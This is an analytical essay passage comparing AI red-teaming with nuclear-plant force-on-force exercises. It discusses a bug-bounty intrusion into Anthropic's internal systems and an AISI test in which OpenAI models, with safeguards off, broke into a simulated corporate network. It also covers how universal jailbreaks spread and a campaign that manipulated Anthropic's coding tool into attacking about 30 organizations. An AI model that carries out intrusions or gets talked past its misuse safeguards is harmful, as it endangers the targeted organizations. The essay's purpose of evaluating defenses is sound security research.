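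凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting, states that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. Cathedral reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal chats about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights, code for its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models.

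Whether Anthropic's defense failed depends partly on what it was supposed to protect. The attackers never took the model weights, but they took a good deal if the target set also includes salaries and private discussions about unreleased technology. The NRC settles the target set before a force-on-force exercise, while Cathedral and Anthropic were arguing about it afterward.

The result also depended on which software the red team could attack. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to the business tools that Anthropic buys from other companies. A red team limited to Anthropic's own software would have reported a success for the defense. Cathedral's headline figure of under 12 hours also seems to leave out the failed days, so anyone using it to measure the defense's margin would want to know when the timing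 began.

Cathedral called its findings a wake-up call for American companies and described a serious gap between new attack methods and the defenses around the country's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the program's rules, and had not accurately disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

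If Cathedral did break the rules, it would be fair to criticize its conduct, but the vulnerability would be just as serious, because real attackers ignore such rules. The possible lack of disclosure weakens the evidence more, because outsiders need a full record to judge what the attackers could have done. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post, concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

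Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. "Breached in 12 hours" alone leaves out this point in Anthropic's favor. It would be more informative to know how long the agents had been inside before they lost access, and whether an attacker who wanted to cause damage could have done so in that time.

### An attacker's win needs conditions too

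AISI published an even more one-sided result on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for testing attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These models played the attackers, so their wins are equivalent to force-on-force exercises that the guards lost. The conditions matter as much here as they do when the guards win. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started much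 as if somebody had already broken in. The closest nuclear equivalent would be a team starting inside the outer fence and attacking a plant that had working locks and alarms but no guards.

The test had no defenders, who could have made a great difference. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A good security team would have had that long to notice the attack, but the test cannot show whether it would have. The success rate also doesn't show the newer model's progress, because both models succeeded in every completed run. The newer one took about a third of the time, and its median cost was $168, down from $429.

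Other conditions made the attack harder. The models had no internet access and, unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, nobody had planted a way in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer openings. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities. Because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, the result doesn't measure how often a member of the public could get the models to carry out such an attack.

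The wins are hard to dismiss. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer, but the models beat it the first time AISI used it, so they can hardly have learned that particular test. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are less conclusive, because AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different instructions. A defender who had tested the network only against that model could have reported that every attack failed.

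In its next version of the range, AISI plans to separate two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which should show how much the extra access helped. Adding human defenders would answer a more important question but would make each run slower and more expensive.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI tests have a great advantage over mock attacks on nuclear plants because testers can repeat them cheaply. Anthropic had 141,006 test runs to review, while the NRC's full figures for seven mostly normal years cover 259 exercises. If a red team made 3,000 independent attempts and all failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.1%. But that bound covers only the kinds of attack the team tried, and testing thousands of variations on an old jailbreak provides little evidence about a new one.

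A successful attack on an AI model is also much easier to copy than one on a plant. Attackers who find a weak spot in one plant's fence cannot use it at the next plant, and they would still need weapons, people and a willingness to die. Somebody who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of expert time per user. An average success rate is therefore a weaker guide to safety for AI models than for plants, because a single reliable attack may be enough for every attacker.

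Repairs can spread just as fast. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can block a jailbreak for all its users at once, whereas each nuclear plant has to strengthen its own barriers. The developer loses that ability if it releases the weights, because it cannot patch copies that other people run. Test results also go out of date sooner for AI systems, because a developer may update its safeguards several times in the month after a test, while a plant's walls will probably stay much the same.

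AI developers can also learn from real attacks, which nuclear plants hardly ever face. People constantly attack AI systems and use them to attack others. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers, who Anthropic believes were a Chinese state-sponsored group, manipulated the company's coding tool into trying to infiltrate about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases.

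The attackers in that campaign had different success rates against the tool's safeguards and against the targets' defenses. They got the tool to work for them, so its safeguards against misuse had failed before it reached the first target. Most of the targets' own defenses then held. A developer that counted only the successful intrusions would overstate how well its safeguards worked.

Data from real attacks are incomplete too, because developers can count only the misuse they detect. A jailbreak that also evades the developer's monitors goes uncounted. Still, developers could compare the jailbreaks they catch in real use with those their red teams had already found. If most of the real ones were new, the red teams would be missing too much, however low the attack success rate in their tests. The NRC has no comparable way to check its scenarios.
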